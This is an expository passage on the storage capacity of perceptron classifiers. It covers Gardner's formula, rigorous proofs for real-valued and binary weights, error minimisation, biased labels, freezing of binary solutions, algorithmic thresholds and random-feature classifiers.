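α ∫_{−∞}^{κ} (κ−t)² φ(t) dt = 1,

which is Gardner's formula.

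Multiplying both sides by N gives a limit on the patterns' total squared shortfall. A pattern's shortfall is the amount by which its initial stability falls below the margin, or zero if it meets the margin. The sum of the squared shortfalls over all P patterns cannot exceed N. At κ = 0, half the patterns already have the right sign and add nothing to the sum. The other half add 1 each on average, so the sum reaches N when P = 2N.

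Geometrically, S is the fraction of directions in which the weights can still move. Each pattern exactly at the margin fixes one direction of the weight vector, so k such patterns leave N − k directions free, and S = 1 − k/N. Every pattern with t below κ ends up at the margin, so the fraction of patterns there is Φ(κ). At capacity with κ = 1, this is 84 per cent of 0.52N patterns, or about 0.44N, and S is about 0.56. At capacity with zero margin, half of the 2N patterns are at the margin, which leaves no free directions.

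Clark and Sompolinsky also examine a shortcut that treats the coefficients as independent of the patterns, which amounts to setting S = 1. The shortcut still gives the right capacity because S cancels. But the squared length of w can also be calculated from the average coefficient, which leads to the condition ακ⟨c⟩ = 1. With S = 1 and κ = 1, this condition gives a capacity of 0.92 instead of 0.52. With the correct S of 0.56, the two calculations agree.

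Mézard's version is longer because it tracks the whole set of solutions and allows for errors. Its main advantage is that it shows what replica symmetry assumes physically. Across the solutions for a given set of patterns, different weights must be nearly uncorrelated, and so must the stabilities of different patterns. Both conditions can fail when the solutions form separate groups, because knowing a few weights may then identify the group and thus many of the other weights. This problem arises for weights restricted to ±1 even without a margin.

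### Proofs for real-valued weights

With real-valued weights and a margin of zero or more, the solutions form a single convex region on the sphere, so they cannot split into separate groups. Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, turned this observation into a proof of Gardner's results for all loads and all κ ≥ 0. For random ±1 inputs, they proved that (ln V)/N approaches the replica formula below α_c(κ) and goes to minus infinity above it. They also proved that its variation between datasets disappears in large systems. (They had to put a floor under the logarithm, since V can be zero by bad luck at any load, for example if two patterns make exactly opposite demands.)

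Their proof rests on the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a nineteenth-century result about parallel slices through a convex body. The theorem limits how widely the solutions can spread in any direction, which makes the correlations between weights small enough for a rigorous cavity argument. For this argument, they first replaced the strict requirement on each pattern with a smooth penalty. Removing the smoothing was the hardest technical step.

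Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, gave a simpler proof for the capacity alone. It uses an inequality by Yehoram Gordon to compare the P × N matrix of random inputs with two random Gaussian vectors, one with P components and one with N. The proof adds κ to each component of the P-vector and replaces negative results with zero. If the resulting vector is longer than the N-vector, the probability that any weights fit the patterns falls exponentially with N. The squared lengths are close to P/α_c(κ) and N, respectively, so the comparison gives the same limit on P as the cavity method, about α_c(κ)N.

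To show that solutions do exist below α_c(κ), Stojnic allows weight vectors shorter than √N. When κ is positive, this doesn't change whether a solution exists, because lengthening a vector that meets the margin only increases its stabilities. Allowing shorter vectors also turns the sphere into a solid ball, which is convex, so the inequality can be used in the other direction. The argument is for Gaussian inputs. Stojnic says that standard techniques extend it to ±1 inputs, but doesn't give the details.

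Talagrand's *Intersecting random half-spaces* (2000) covers a different case, in which the classifier may miss patterns at a penalty controlled by a temperature. It proves formulas by Gardner and Bernard Derrida for ±1 weights when the temperature is sufficiently high, which makes the penalty mild. Capacity concerns the opposite limit, in which a single missed pattern disqualifies the weights. Stojnic also credits a book by Talagrand with a proof of the capacity formula for real-valued weights.

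### The fewest errors above capacity

Beyond the capacity, some patterns must fall short of the margin κ. Gardner and Derrida asked in 1988 how small the number of such patterns can be. They defined the energy of a weight vector as the number of patterns with a stability below κ, and used the replica method to find the lowest energy.

Their answer has a simple interpretation in terms of the budget. The patterns with the lowest initial stabilities are the most expensive to correct, so the best policy is to give up on those and correct the rest. If x is the largest shortfall worth correcting, it satisfies

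α ∫_{κ−x}^{κ} (κ−t)² φ(t) dt = 1,

and the fraction of patterns left below the margin is Φ(κ−x). At load 3 with κ = 0, x is about 1.84 and the fraction is 3.3 per cent. With 1,000 weights and 3,000 patterns, that is about 100 errors. Fitting 2,000 patterns perfectly and guessing the other 1,000 would produce about 500. At load 4 the error rate is still only about 6 per cent.

This solution leaves a gap in the stabilities. With κ = 0, each pattern is either on the correct side of the hyperplane or at least x away on the wrong side, because a narrow miss takes only a small adjustment to correct.

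However, the set of weight vectors that make a given number of errors is generally not convex. Different solutions may misclassify different patterns, and a weighted average of two solutions may make more errors than either. Replica symmetry is therefore unreliable, and the percentages above are somewhat too low. Shcherbina and Tirozzi note that their proof does not extend to this version of the problem, for which rigorous results at the time covered only small loads.

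### When most labels are the same

Gardner (1987) found that capacity is higher for biased labels than for balanced ones. This is expected, since if 99 per cent of the labels are +1, a classifier that always outputs +1 is right on nearly every pattern. She studied an associative memory storing words in which every bit has the same mean m. The bits of a word serve as both inputs and labels, so both have the same bias.

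Berg and Engel (1997), in *The cell spectrum of perceptrons with biased patterns*, separated the two effects and found that the size of the input bias does not matter as long as it is not zero. When the inputs share a non-zero mean, the weights can add almost the same constant u to every weighted sum, as an explicit bias would. A smaller mean requires a larger component of the weight vector along it, but in a large system this component is still a negligible part of the vector's length. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and there is no explicit bias, the classifier cannot add this constant, and the capacity stays at 2 however uneven the labels are.

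The constant gives patterns with the common label a head start of u and the others a handicap of the same size. Let p be the share of the common label and B(κ) = 1/α_c(κ), which is the average cost of a pattern at margin κ. At zero margin, the capacity for unbalanced labels is then given by

1/α = min over u of { p B(−u) + (1−p) B(u) }.

Stojnic applies the same comparison method to Gardner's more general version with a margin, and confirms it.

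When the two labels are equally common, the best u is zero and the capacity is 2 labels per weight. The capacity rises to 3.9 when 90 per cent of labels are alike, and to about 19 when 99 per cent are. But predictable labels carry less information. A label that is +1 with probability p = 0.99 carries 0.081 bits on average, so 1,000 weights store about 1,550 bits in 19,200 such labels, compared with 2,000 bits in 2,000 balanced labels. At p = 0.9 they store about 1,840 bits. As p approaches 1, the capacity grows without limit while the stored information falls towards 0.72 bits per weight.

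Information does not rise with capacity because the rare labels, which carry most of it, use a lot of the budget. In the 99 per cent example the best u is 1.72, and each rare pattern uses 3.95 units of the budget on average, so the 192 rare patterns use about three-quarters of it. As the rare label becomes rarer, the information in each one grows in proportion to ln(1/(1−p)), but the handicap also grows, so each one uses more of the budget. In the limit, each natural unit of information (1.44 bits) uses two weights, which gives the figure of 0.72 bits per weight.

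Theumann and Erichsen (1991), in *Gardner-Derrida neural networks with correlated patterns*, allowed errors in networks of this kind. They found that the smallest possible fraction of errors dropped drastically and that the replica-symmetric solution was stable under a wider range of conditions.

### Negative margins

A negative margin relaxes the requirement. With κ = −0.5, a pattern may lie on the wrong side of the hyperplane by up to 0.5. Unlike Gardner and Derrida's count of errors, this rule limits the size of each error rather than the number of errors.

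Gardner's formula gives a capacity of 4.8 at κ = −0.5 and 13.3 at κ = −1, but these numbers are too high. With a negative margin, each pattern removes a cap smaller than a hemisphere, and the region of the sphere that remains is not convex. Malatesta explains that this region can even split into disconnected pieces before the last solution disappears. Copies in different pieces overlap less than copies in the same piece, which violates the formula's assumption that all pairs overlap equally.

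The formula is still an upper bound when κ is negative. Talagrand had conjectured this, and Stojnic proved it by noting that the half of his argument showing that no solutions exist above α_c(κ) does not depend on the sign of κ. The other half fails because it allows shorter weight vectors, and with a negative margin the zero vector satisfies every constraint at any load.

Calculating the true capacity requires replica symmetry breaking, which allows different pairs of copies to have different overlaps. Malatesta describes a version with two overlap values as an approximation, and expects the correct answer to require the full scheme, which has a hierarchy of values. Annesi's thesis, *Statistical Physics Methods for Non-Convex Neural Network Models* (2025), studies the capacity with this full scheme. It also describes the solutions as star-shaped, meaning that some of them connect to the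 others by direct paths made up entirely of solutions, even though two arbitrary solutions may have no such path between them. In numerical tests, solutions found by training algorithms had the same connectivity.

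## Weights restricted to plus or minus one

Computers and synapses store each weight with limited precision. The extreme case is one bit per weight, where every weight is either +1 or −1. Physicists call such a classifier an Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets, and computer scientists call it a binary perceptron. It has only 2^N possible weight vectors, which are the corners of an N-dimensional cube. Its solutions are the corners that lie inside the region whose volume Gardner calculated.

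On average, 2^(N−P) of the ±1 weight vectors fit P random labels. Above a load of P/N = 1, this number shrinks exponentially with N, which again gives the counting bound of one pattern per one-bit weight. The true capacity is lower, about 0.833 patterns per weight.

As with the mean volume in Gardner's problem, rare datasets dominate this average. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns the average is 2^100, yet almost every dataset has no solution. The rare datasets are easy to recognise by multiplying each input by its label, adding up the P resulting vectors and measuring the squared length of the sum. In ordinary data with 1,000 weights, this squared length is close to PN and varies by about 4.5 per cent. Drawing datasets in proportion to their number of solutions amounts to choosing a weight vector first and keeping only patterns that it fits. Each input multiplied by its label then leans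 slightly towards that vector, and at load 0.9 the squared length is about 57 per cent larger. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, point out that this length distinguishes the rare datasets at every load.

### Where the entropy reaches zero

Krauth and Mézard therefore averaged the logarithm of the number of solutions, using the replica method. Divided by N, this logarithm is the entropy. With zero margin, the formula is

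entropy = E ln(2 cosh(√r Z)) − r(1−q)/2 + α E ln Φ(√q Z/√(1−q)),

where E is an average over the standard Gaussian variable Z. The last term also appears in Gardner's formula for real-valued weights. The other two count corners of the cube, where Gardner's formula measures area on the sphere. The overlap q between two typical solutions and the auxiliary number r take the values at which the expression is stationary.

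With no patterns the entropy is ln 2, since all 2^N corners are solutions. It falls as the load rises and reaches zero at about 0.833. At that point q is 0.56, so two typical solutions still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights. Real-valued solutions, by contrast, become more alike as the load rises, until they coincide at capacity.

Gardner and Derrida had looked for the load at which q reaches 1, the criterion that works for real-valued weights. They found 4/π (about 1.27), which the counting bound rules out. Krauth and Mézard noticed that the entropy is already negative at that load. A negative entropy would mean a number of solutions between zero and one, so the formula must fail above 0.833, where the entropy becomes negative. Nakajima (2025) proved in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* that the equations for q and r have exactly one solution at every load below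 4/π and none at or above it.

To describe what happens above 0.833, Krauth and Mézard let the copies fall into groups, with overlap 1 within a group and a smaller overlap q between groups. This calculation gave the same capacity and suggested that each group of solutions is tiny, perhaps a single point. Simulations of small systems at the time gave 0.75 ± 0.05, only just compatible with the prediction. A test with negative margins agreed better. At load 10, the theory predicted a best margin of −1.508, and Krauth and Opper measured −1.52 ± 0.02.

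### Upper bounds from 1 to 0.847

The counting bound was surprisingly hard to improve. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche lowered it to 0.9963 in the 1990s, and Talagrand independently proved that the capacity is below 1 by a small amount he did not calculate. Krauth and Mézard had sketched a much better argument in 1989, but it relied on Gardner's volume formula, which nobody had yet proved. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved the formula, and *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) gives the whole argument in two pages.

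The real-valued solutions fill a fraction V of the sphere. If the 2^N corners were scattered over the sphere at random, about 2^N × V of them would be solutions. The corners are not random points, but Gaussian inputs look the same from every direction. Rotating the cube at random therefore leaves the probability of a solution unchanged, and it makes each corner a uniformly random point on the sphere. Setting q to ½ in Gardner's formula gives an upper bound on the typical volume:

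(ln V)/N ≤ −α + ½(1 − ln 2) = −α + 0.1534.

At load 0.847 the right-hand side is −0.6936, which is below −ln 2 = −0.6931. The expected number of solutions then shrinks exponentially, so the capacity is at most 0.847. The gap is about 0.0004 rather than the note's figure of more than 0.002, but any positive gap is enough. The argument does not lower the bound to 0.833 because it still averages over orientations of the cube, and in a few orientations far more corners are solutions than in the typical one.

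### Ding and Sun's lower bound

Proofs that solutions exist usually use the second-moment method. If the mean of the squared number of solutions is at most C times the square of the mean number, then at least one solution exists with probability at least 1/C. Here rare datasets dominate both means, and the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean grows exponentially.

Jian Ding and Nike Sun found a way around this in work first published in 2018. They run a few rounds of approximate message passing, an iterative method, to estimate the centre of the solution set, which is the average of all solutions. Conditional on the results of these rounds, the data are still Gaussian, so the averages used in the proof can still be calculated. Ding and Sun then count only the solutions that lie in the expected position relative to the estimated centre. They can ignore the others because they only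 need to prove that at least one solution exists.

Let λ be the similarity between two solutions after subtracting the centre from each. An explicit function of λ compares, on an exponential scale, the number of pairs with that similarity to the number of unrelated pairs. Ding and Sun's proof also requires this function to be negative everywhere except at λ = 0, where the solutions are unrelated, and λ = 1, where they coincide. The function must also meet two conditions on its shape at these points. Ding and Sun checked it by ordinary numerical integration, which has no guaranteed error bound, and stated their theorem with the condition as a hypothesis.

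Even with the hypothesis, the theorem shows only that below 0.833 the probability of a solution does not fall to zero, so it could stay at 10 per cent. Changji Xu proved for ±1 inputs, and Shuta Nakajima and Sun then proved for a much wider class, that the probability drops from near 1 to near 0 within a range of loads that becomes arbitrarily narrow as N grows. So if the probability stays above some positive constant at one load, it is close to 1 at any lower load. Their theorem does not give the position of the drop, and by itself it allows the position to drift with N, but it does show that the position is the same for Gaussian inputs as for the ±1 inputs of the original problem.

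### Huang's upper bound and the last two conditions

Proving that no solution exists above 0.833 requires ruling out every candidate, so Ding and Sun's selection of solutions does not help there. In *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, Huang (2024) chooses a centre for the solution set and a typical slack for each pattern before drawing the data. He then draws data for which these choices satisfy the physicists' equations for the centre. The equations are linear in the data, so the data remain Gaussian and the expected number of solutions is tractable. Most of the work is in proving that anything exponentially unlikely in this artificial model is also exponentially unlikely for real data, which requires the equations to have essentially only one solution of the expected kind.

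The remaining condition was that a certain function of two variables is never positive. This function gives the exponential growth rate, at the critical load, of the expected number of solutions, sorted by their position relative to the centre. If the condition holds, solutions disappear above a load of 0.833. Plots supported the condition, but Huang could not prove it.

*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, July 2026) verified both this condition and Ding and Sun's. This proves Krauth and Mézard's prediction, and the constant lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. A classifier with 1,000 one-bit weights can fit about 833 random patterns.

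A plot checks a function at finitely many points, with rounding errors. Shmalo instead used interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with an interval that contains it. If the interval containing a function's values over a whole cell lies below zero, the function is negative throughout that cell. The domain of Huang's function is an infinite plane, which no finite set of cells can cover, so Shmalo changed variables to map the plane into a bounded region. The function is also zero at its peak, so the interval for any cell containing the peak must include zero. Away from the peak, 3,321 cells were enough to show that the function is negative. Near the peak, Shmalo proved that an upper bound on the function curves downward along every ray from the peak. The bound has value zero and slope zero at the start of each ray, so it never rises above zero.

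The check of Ding and Sun's condition was similar. Some constants in an early version of their paper failed the interval test, and Shmalo corrected the step that used them.

Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of this work in long unattended sessions, and Shmalo supervised them and reviewed the mathematics. Independent cross-checks caught two errors, including a wrong sign in a derivative. Interval arithmetic could not have caught either error, because it guarantees that the calculations are correct but doesn't check the formulas.

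The theorem is for zero margin. Huang's upper bound also covers other margins, but each comes with its own numerical conditions.

### Finding a solution

With real-valued weights, a solution that exists is usually easy to find, since linear programming finds one in polynomial time at any load below 2. With binary weights, trying all 2^N weight vectors is infeasible even for 100 weights, and simple shortcuts lose most of the capacity. Krauth and Mézard cite a result by Sompolinsky that keeping only the signs of Hebb's couplings gives a capacity of about 0.1.

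Kim and Roche proved that a fast algorithm works at a load of 0.005, which was the highest proven load for a long time. Shuangping Li, Tselil Schramm and Kangjie Zhou raised it to 0.1 in 2025. Jo and Lee's *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (2026) then raised it to 0.327 with an algorithm that sets the weights one at a time and never revises them.

At each step the algorithm reads one input component from all P patterns and chooses the corresponding weight before reading the next. It keeps a running total for each pattern, which must end up positive. If it chose the weights by coin flips, each total would follow a random walk and about half would end below zero. A well-chosen sign pushes the totals in a useful direction, but only slightly for each pattern, because all P totals depend on the same binary choice. In units where the walk ends with variance 1, the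 mean squared push per pattern cannot exceed 2/(πα).

This reduces the problem to finding how strong a push guarantees that a single random walk ends above zero. With perfect foresight, an algorithm would push only the walks that would otherwise end below zero, and only by the missing amount. The mean square of the push would then be ½, which corresponds to a load of 4/π. Without foresight, the algorithm must also push many walks that would have ended above zero anyway. Jo and Lee prove that the required mean square is between 1.736 and 1.944, so the highest load any online algorithm can reach, however much computing time it has, lies between 0.327 and 0.367.

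Algorithms that see all the data at once may find solutions at higher loads. Message-passing heuristics do so in simulations, but without a guarantee. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) found the exact limits of algorithms whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the data, a class that includes many gradient-based methods. These limits are also the solution of a control problem for random walks, but nobody has yet calculated the limit for the binary perceptron. In *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, Li and Schoenbach (2026) say it should be higher than 0.327.

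### Frozen solutions

Much of what is known about this gap comes from a simpler relative, the symmetric binary perceptron, which Benjamin Aubin, Will Perkins and Lenka Zdeborová introduced in 2019. It has no labels. A ±1 weight vector w is a solution if every input satisfies |w·x|/√N ≤ κ, so each input restricts w to a slab around a hyperplane. If w is a solution then so is −w, and the solution set is always centred on zero. The shifting centre that spoils the simple averages in the ordinary model is therefore absent, and the counting bound is exact:

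α_c(κ) = −1/log₂ Pr(|Z| ≤ κ).

At κ = 1 this gives 1.82. Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *Distribution of the threshold for the symmetric perceptron*, proved that the width of the transition is a constant number of patterns regardless of N, whereas for real-valued weights and coin-flip labels it grows like √N.

In both binary models almost every solution is isolated, a property known as strong freezing. In the ordinary model with 10,000 weights, 5,000 patterns and inputs of ±1, for example, flipping one weight changes each pattern's weighted sum by 2, upwards for about half the patterns and downwards for the rest. In a typical solution, around 100 patterns are so close to the hyperplane that a downward change makes them fail. A flip is harmless only if all 100 move upwards, which has a probability of about 2^(−100), so it is very unlikely that any of the 10,000 weights can be flipped harmlessly.

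Flipping more weights does not help until the number flipped is a sizeable fraction of N. Flipping k weights changes the sums by about √k, which puts roughly √(kN) patterns at risk of misclassification. The probability that all of them stay correctly classified is therefore about e^(−c√(kN)) for some constant c. There are at most (eN/k)^k ways to choose the k weights. When k/N is small, the probability shrinks faster than the number of choices grows.

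Krauth and Mézard's calculation had already suggested that solutions come in tiny, widely separated groups, and in 2014 Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima refined this to single isolated solutions. Two groups of mathematicians proved strong freezing for the symmetric model in 2021. Their proofs start from data built around a chosen solution, where the estimate above is easy to make rigorous, and then carry the result over to ordinary data. That last step fails for the ordinary perceptron because the two kinds of data differ too much.

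In October 2026 Gong and Li proved strong freezing for both models, for every load and margin and for any inputs with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1. With probability approaching 1, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution that differs from them in δN or fewer weights, where δ is a small constant.

The fraction of solutions with a close neighbour has the total number of solutions in its denominator, and in the ordinary model this number fluctuates too much to control. Gong and Li avoid the need to control it. If w is a solution and w′ is a nearby vector, each additional pattern that w fits may rule out w′ and may also reduce the total number of solutions. Patterns that w′ also fits therefore tend to make the denominator larger, and this correlation can only lower the average fraction. Gong and Li make the argument exact by drawing the number of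 patterns from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of patterns of different kinds independent. OpenAI's GPT-6 proposed this step, and Gong and Li found that it extended to the symmetric model and many others.

### Rare clusters and barriers for algorithms

In many other random problems, physicists expect algorithms to fail once solutions freeze, because an almost-correct answer doesn't help locate the nearest correct one. Binary perceptrons are frozen at every load, but several algorithms still succeed. In 2015 Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed that these algorithms find an exponentially small minority of solutions that lie in large, well-connected clusters, rather than the typical solutions, which are isolated.

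Abbe, Li and Sly proved that such clusters exist. At small loads, one can move through a cluster by flipping one weight at a time and reach solutions that differ from the starting one in almost every weight.

Two results from 2026 deal with the other half of the proposal, that algorithms miss the isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms whose output barely moves when the data change slightly. It proves that such an algorithm outputs an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If the algorithm always found isolated solutions, there would nearly always have to be exactly one solution close to the old one after a slight change in the data, but the number of nearby solutions varies too much for that. If a stable algorithm finds some solution almost every time, the probability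 that the solution is isolated goes to zero.

A bound of 0.842 does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80 per cent of the time. In November 2026, Li and Schoenbach ruled this out for online algorithms by proving that the probability of finding an isolated solution tends to zero at every load. Once an online algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights, at most one choice of the remaining weights can give an isolated solution, because two such solutions would be too close together. The algorithm would have to choose each remaining sign correctly without seeing the later inputs. Together with strong freezing, this result implies that Jo and Lee's algorithm finds solutions from the tiny minority that are not isolated.

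But rare clusters alone do not explain the load at which algorithms stop finding solutions. In the symmetric model, Abbe, Li and Sly found large connected clusters at every load below capacity, including loads where no fast algorithm is known to work. The gap between capacity and the loads algorithms can handle is widest when κ is small. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee, by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, works up to a load of order κ², while the capacity is about 1/log₂(1/κ). At κ = 0.01, the capacity is 0.14 and κ² is 0.0001.

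Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, found a geometric barrier to stable algorithms at a load of order κ² log₂(1/κ), only a logarithmic factor above the load that Bansal and Spencer's algorithm reaches. If we change one dataset into another in many small steps and run a stable algorithm at each step, its outputs also change in small steps, so the overlaps between them pass through all intermediate values. Above the barrier, however, no group of m solutions to datasets related in this way has all its pairwise overlaps in a certain intermediate range. Because of this multi-overlap gap property, the algorithm must fail at some step.

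At κ = 1 the gap is much smaller. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) estimates an algorithmic limit of 1.59 to 1.60, compared with the capacity of 1.82. The estimate agrees with an earlier replica calculation, but it is a numerical extrapolation, not a proof.

These barriers rule out only particular classes of algorithms, not every polynomial-time method. Gong and Li caution that large systems of random linear equations over 0 and 1 also have frozen solutions that several classes of local algorithms fail to find, yet Gaussian elimination solves these systems quickly.

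### Fixed signs and prescribed distributions

At zero margin, some other restrictions on the weights reduce capacity less than limiting them to ±1, and others reduce it more. This comparison assumes inputs with independent, mean-zero components and a classifier with no bias term.

| Allowed weights | Capacity at zero margin |
|---|---|
| Any real numbers | 2 |
| Real numbers spread evenly over an interval centred on 0 | at most 1.91 |
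| Real numbers with every sign fixed in advance | 1 |
| +1 or −1 | 0.833 |
| 0 or 1 | at most 0.75 |

Fixed signs matter in models of the brain, where a neuron's connections to others are usually all excitatory or all inhibitory. Their effect on capacity follows from Cover's theorem. Requiring the first weight to be positive is the same as requiring the classifier to label the input (1, 0, 0, …, 0) as +1, so each fixed sign adds one more pattern to fit. With all N signs fixed, the classifier must fit P + N patterns. If the distribution of the inputs is symmetric around zero in every component, it succeeds with probability exactly one half at P + N = 2N, which gives a capacity of 1. If 30 per cent of the signs are fixed, the capacity is 1.7.

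Stojnic's comparison of two random vectors, used for real-valued weights, also gives an upper bound on capacity when the distribution of weights is prescribed. The bound depends on how closely an allowed weight vector can align with a random Gaussian vector. They align best when the largest weight is paired with the largest Gaussian component, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. For weights with mean square 1, the capacity at any margin is at most ρ² times Gardner's value, where ρ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. A Gaussian distribution of weights has ρ = 1, so the bound equals Gardner's value. A uniform distribution has ρ² = 3/π, so the capacity is at least 4.5 per cent below Gardner's value.

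The best ±1 weights copy the signs of the Gaussian components, which gives ρ² = 2/π and a bound of 4/π at zero margin. Gardner and Derrida's impossible capacity is thus a valid upper bound, but too weak. Stojnic (2013), in *Discrete perceptrons*, proved that such replica-symmetric values are upper bounds for ±1 weights and for 0/1 weights, and that they are exact when each weight may lie anywhere between −1 and +1. At zero margin, restricting weights to this range does not reduce the capacity, because shrinking a weight vector to fit the limits leaves all the labels unchanged.

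The bound for ±1 weights becomes accurate when the margin κ is large. As Jo and Lee note, the capacity then approaches 2/(πκ²), compared with 1/κ² for real-valued weights. Restricting weights to ±1 reduces capacity by 58 per cent at zero margin, but by only about 36 per cent at large margins. The online algorithm can also find solutions there at loads close to the full capacity for ±1 weights.

Weights of 0 and 1 take up as much memory as ±1 weights but fit fewer patterns, because all the weight vectors point in broadly the same direction. Two random vectors in which half the weights are 1 have an overlap of about ½, while two random ±1 vectors have an overlap near zero. If a pattern's inputs have a large positive sum and its label is −1, nearly all 0/1 vectors misclassify it. Calculating the expected number of solutions with these sums held fixed lowers the counting bound from 1 to about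 0.75. The vectors that determine this bound have roughly 36 per cent of their weights equal to 1.

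## Fixed random features

The limits derived so far depend on the numbers that reach the classifier, not on where those numbers come from. One way to gain capacity is therefore to manufacture more inputs. A random-feature classifier does this by computing N features from D raw inputs:

hⱼ = σ(fⱼ·x) for j = 1, …, N

The vectors fⱼ are random and stay fixed during training. The activation function σ is usually nonlinear. Common choices are the sign function, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and the smooth S-shaped functions tanh and erf. The trained linear classifier, called the readout, outputs the sign of w·h. Below, each fⱼ has length 1, and the raw inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, so fⱼ·x also has variance 1.

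### When the capacity is 2N

The readout is an ordinary linear classifier with N inputs, so Cover's theorem applies. If the feature vectors are in general position, the capacity is 2N, whatever D is.

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* that almost every choice of points has feature vectors in general position if and only if the feature vectors of every set of inputs with positive volume span all N dimensions.

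Tanh passes the test. Suppose the features of some set with positive volume fit into fewer than N dimensions. Then some combination Σ wⱼ tanh(fⱼ·x), with fixed weights that are not all zero, would be zero on the whole set. Because tanh is analytic (it equals its power series near every point), the combination would be zero everywhere, and so would each term of its power series around zero. Then Σ wⱼ(fⱼ·x)^k would be zero for every odd k. But once k is at least N − 1, the k-th powers of N different projections are linearly independent, so all the weights would have to be zero.

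This argument holds even with two raw inputs. A classifier with 1,000 tanh features of points in a plane has a capacity of 2,000, although the feature vectors vary so little along many directions of the 1,000-dimensional feature space that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would erase the variation.

### Activations that run out of dimensions

Random features with a linear activation do not increase capacity. If σ(u) = u, every feature is a weighted sum of the same D inputs, so the features span at most D dimensions and the capacity is at most 2D.

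Squaring the projections raises capacity only up to a limit set by the number of inputs, D. The feature (f·x)² is a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ, and D inputs have D(D+1)/2 different products. With D = 10 there are 55, so 1,000 squared features store only about 110 patterns. Cubes span 220 dimensions, fourth powers 715 and fifth powers 2,002, so 1,000 features reach their full capacity of 2,000 patterns only at the fifth power. With D = 100, squares span 5,050 dimensions, so 1,000 squared features reach full capacity.

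Any polynomial activation has a ceiling of this kind. Häberle and Bölcskei recommend non-polynomial activations for scattering networks, which pass images or sound through several layers of fixed filters before a trained classifier. They also advise using up the available dimensions within the first few layers, and find that pooling, which merges neighbouring values, generally lowers capacity.

Sign and ReLU, which are not polynomials, fail the exact test for another reason. The N planes fⱼ·x = 0 cut the input space into cones. Inside one cone, all the sign features are constant and each ReLU feature is either zero or linear in x, so the ReLU feature vectors of inputs in that cone span at most D dimensions.

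This matters a great deal when there are few raw inputs. In the plane, 1,000 sign features make 2,000 wedges. Two points in the same wedge must have the same label, and points in opposite wedges must have opposite labels. 37 points in random directions have an even chance of avoiding a conflict, so the capacity is about 37 instead of 2,000. With 100 raw inputs, there are more than 10^139 cones. Random inputs in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular inputs share a cone with probability 2^(−1000).

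The number of features needed depends on the angles between the inputs. A random sign feature gives different values to two inputs at an angle θ with probability θ/π. With 100 features, two inputs one degree apart get the same value on every feature 57 per cent of the time. With 1,000 features, this happens 0.4 per cent of the time.

Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, proved a guarantee for P inputs in any dimension. If every pair of inputs is at least θ apart and at least θ away from being opposite, a constant times P/θ features make every labelling possible with high probability, regardless of the input dimension. The best earlier bound for sign features in general dimension grew exponentially with P.

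The proof adds one feature at a time. Each feature contributes a list h of P values, one per input, and together the lists must span all P dimensions. If the lists so far do not, there are coefficients aᵢ, not all zero, for which Σ aᵢhᵢ = 0 on every one of them. A new feature adds a dimension to the span if its list breaks this relation.

Suppose a slight nudge to the new random vector f changes the feature's sign on exactly one of the inputs with nonzero coefficients. The sum then changes by 2aᵢ, so it cannot be zero both before and after. A nudge of the right size does this with probability at least θ/2π. The vector has the same distribution before and after the nudge, so a single random feature breaks the relation with probability at least half of that, θ/4π. The proof extends to ReLU and its powers, but not to pure polynomials, because it requires an activation with a kink or jump at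 zero.

When θ is 60 degrees, θ/4π is 1/12, so on average at most 12 features per input are needed. Typical data requires fewer, but the bound holds even for the worst arrangement of inputs with those angles.

### Fewer features than raw inputs

When N is less than D and the activation is linear, the features are a random projection of the input into N dimensions. The projected inputs are normally in general position, so the capacity falls from 2D to 2N.

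The margin shrinks well before that limit. For 500 random patterns with 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs, the best margin is 1.03. Projecting the inputs onto 500 random perpendicular directions keeps them Gaussian but doubles the load to 1, and the best margin falls to 0.47. With 300 directions it is about 0.12, and with 250 the patterns have a 50% chance of being separable.

Patterns separated by a wide margin stay separable when projected to far fewer dimensions. If the inputs and the weight vector have length 1, each pattern's margin is the cosine of the angle between its input and the weight vector. A random projection to N dimensions changes this cosine by about 1/√N. If 1,000 patterns all have a cosine of at least 0.2 on the correct side, projecting to 400 dimensions keeps them all on that side with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whether the original dimension D was 1,000 or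 a million. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar step, in which two separable sets stay separable with constant probability after a Gaussian projection to enough dimensions.

Random labels rarely allow such a wide margin. At load 1 with 1,000 inputs, the best margin is 0.47, a cosine of only 0.015. By the same estimate, the old weight vector would need a projection to about 70,000 dimensions to keep classifying correctly. Retraining in the projected space requires only slightly more than 500 dimensions.

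### What the frozen numbers cost

A classifier with D = 100 raw inputs and N = 1,000 tanh features stores about 2,000 random labels, ten times as many as a linear classifier on the raw inputs. That is 2 labels per trained weight. But the random vectors contain another 100,000 numbers, and if these count too, the ratio is about 0.02 labels per number.

Whether it is fairer to count the frozen parameters depends on the question. They contain no information about the labels, and a computer can regenerate them from a short random seed, so they need not be stored. Using them still takes about 100,000 multiplications per input, compared with 1,000 for the readout. Comparisons with networks whose features are trained usually count every parameter, which puts random features at a disadvantage.

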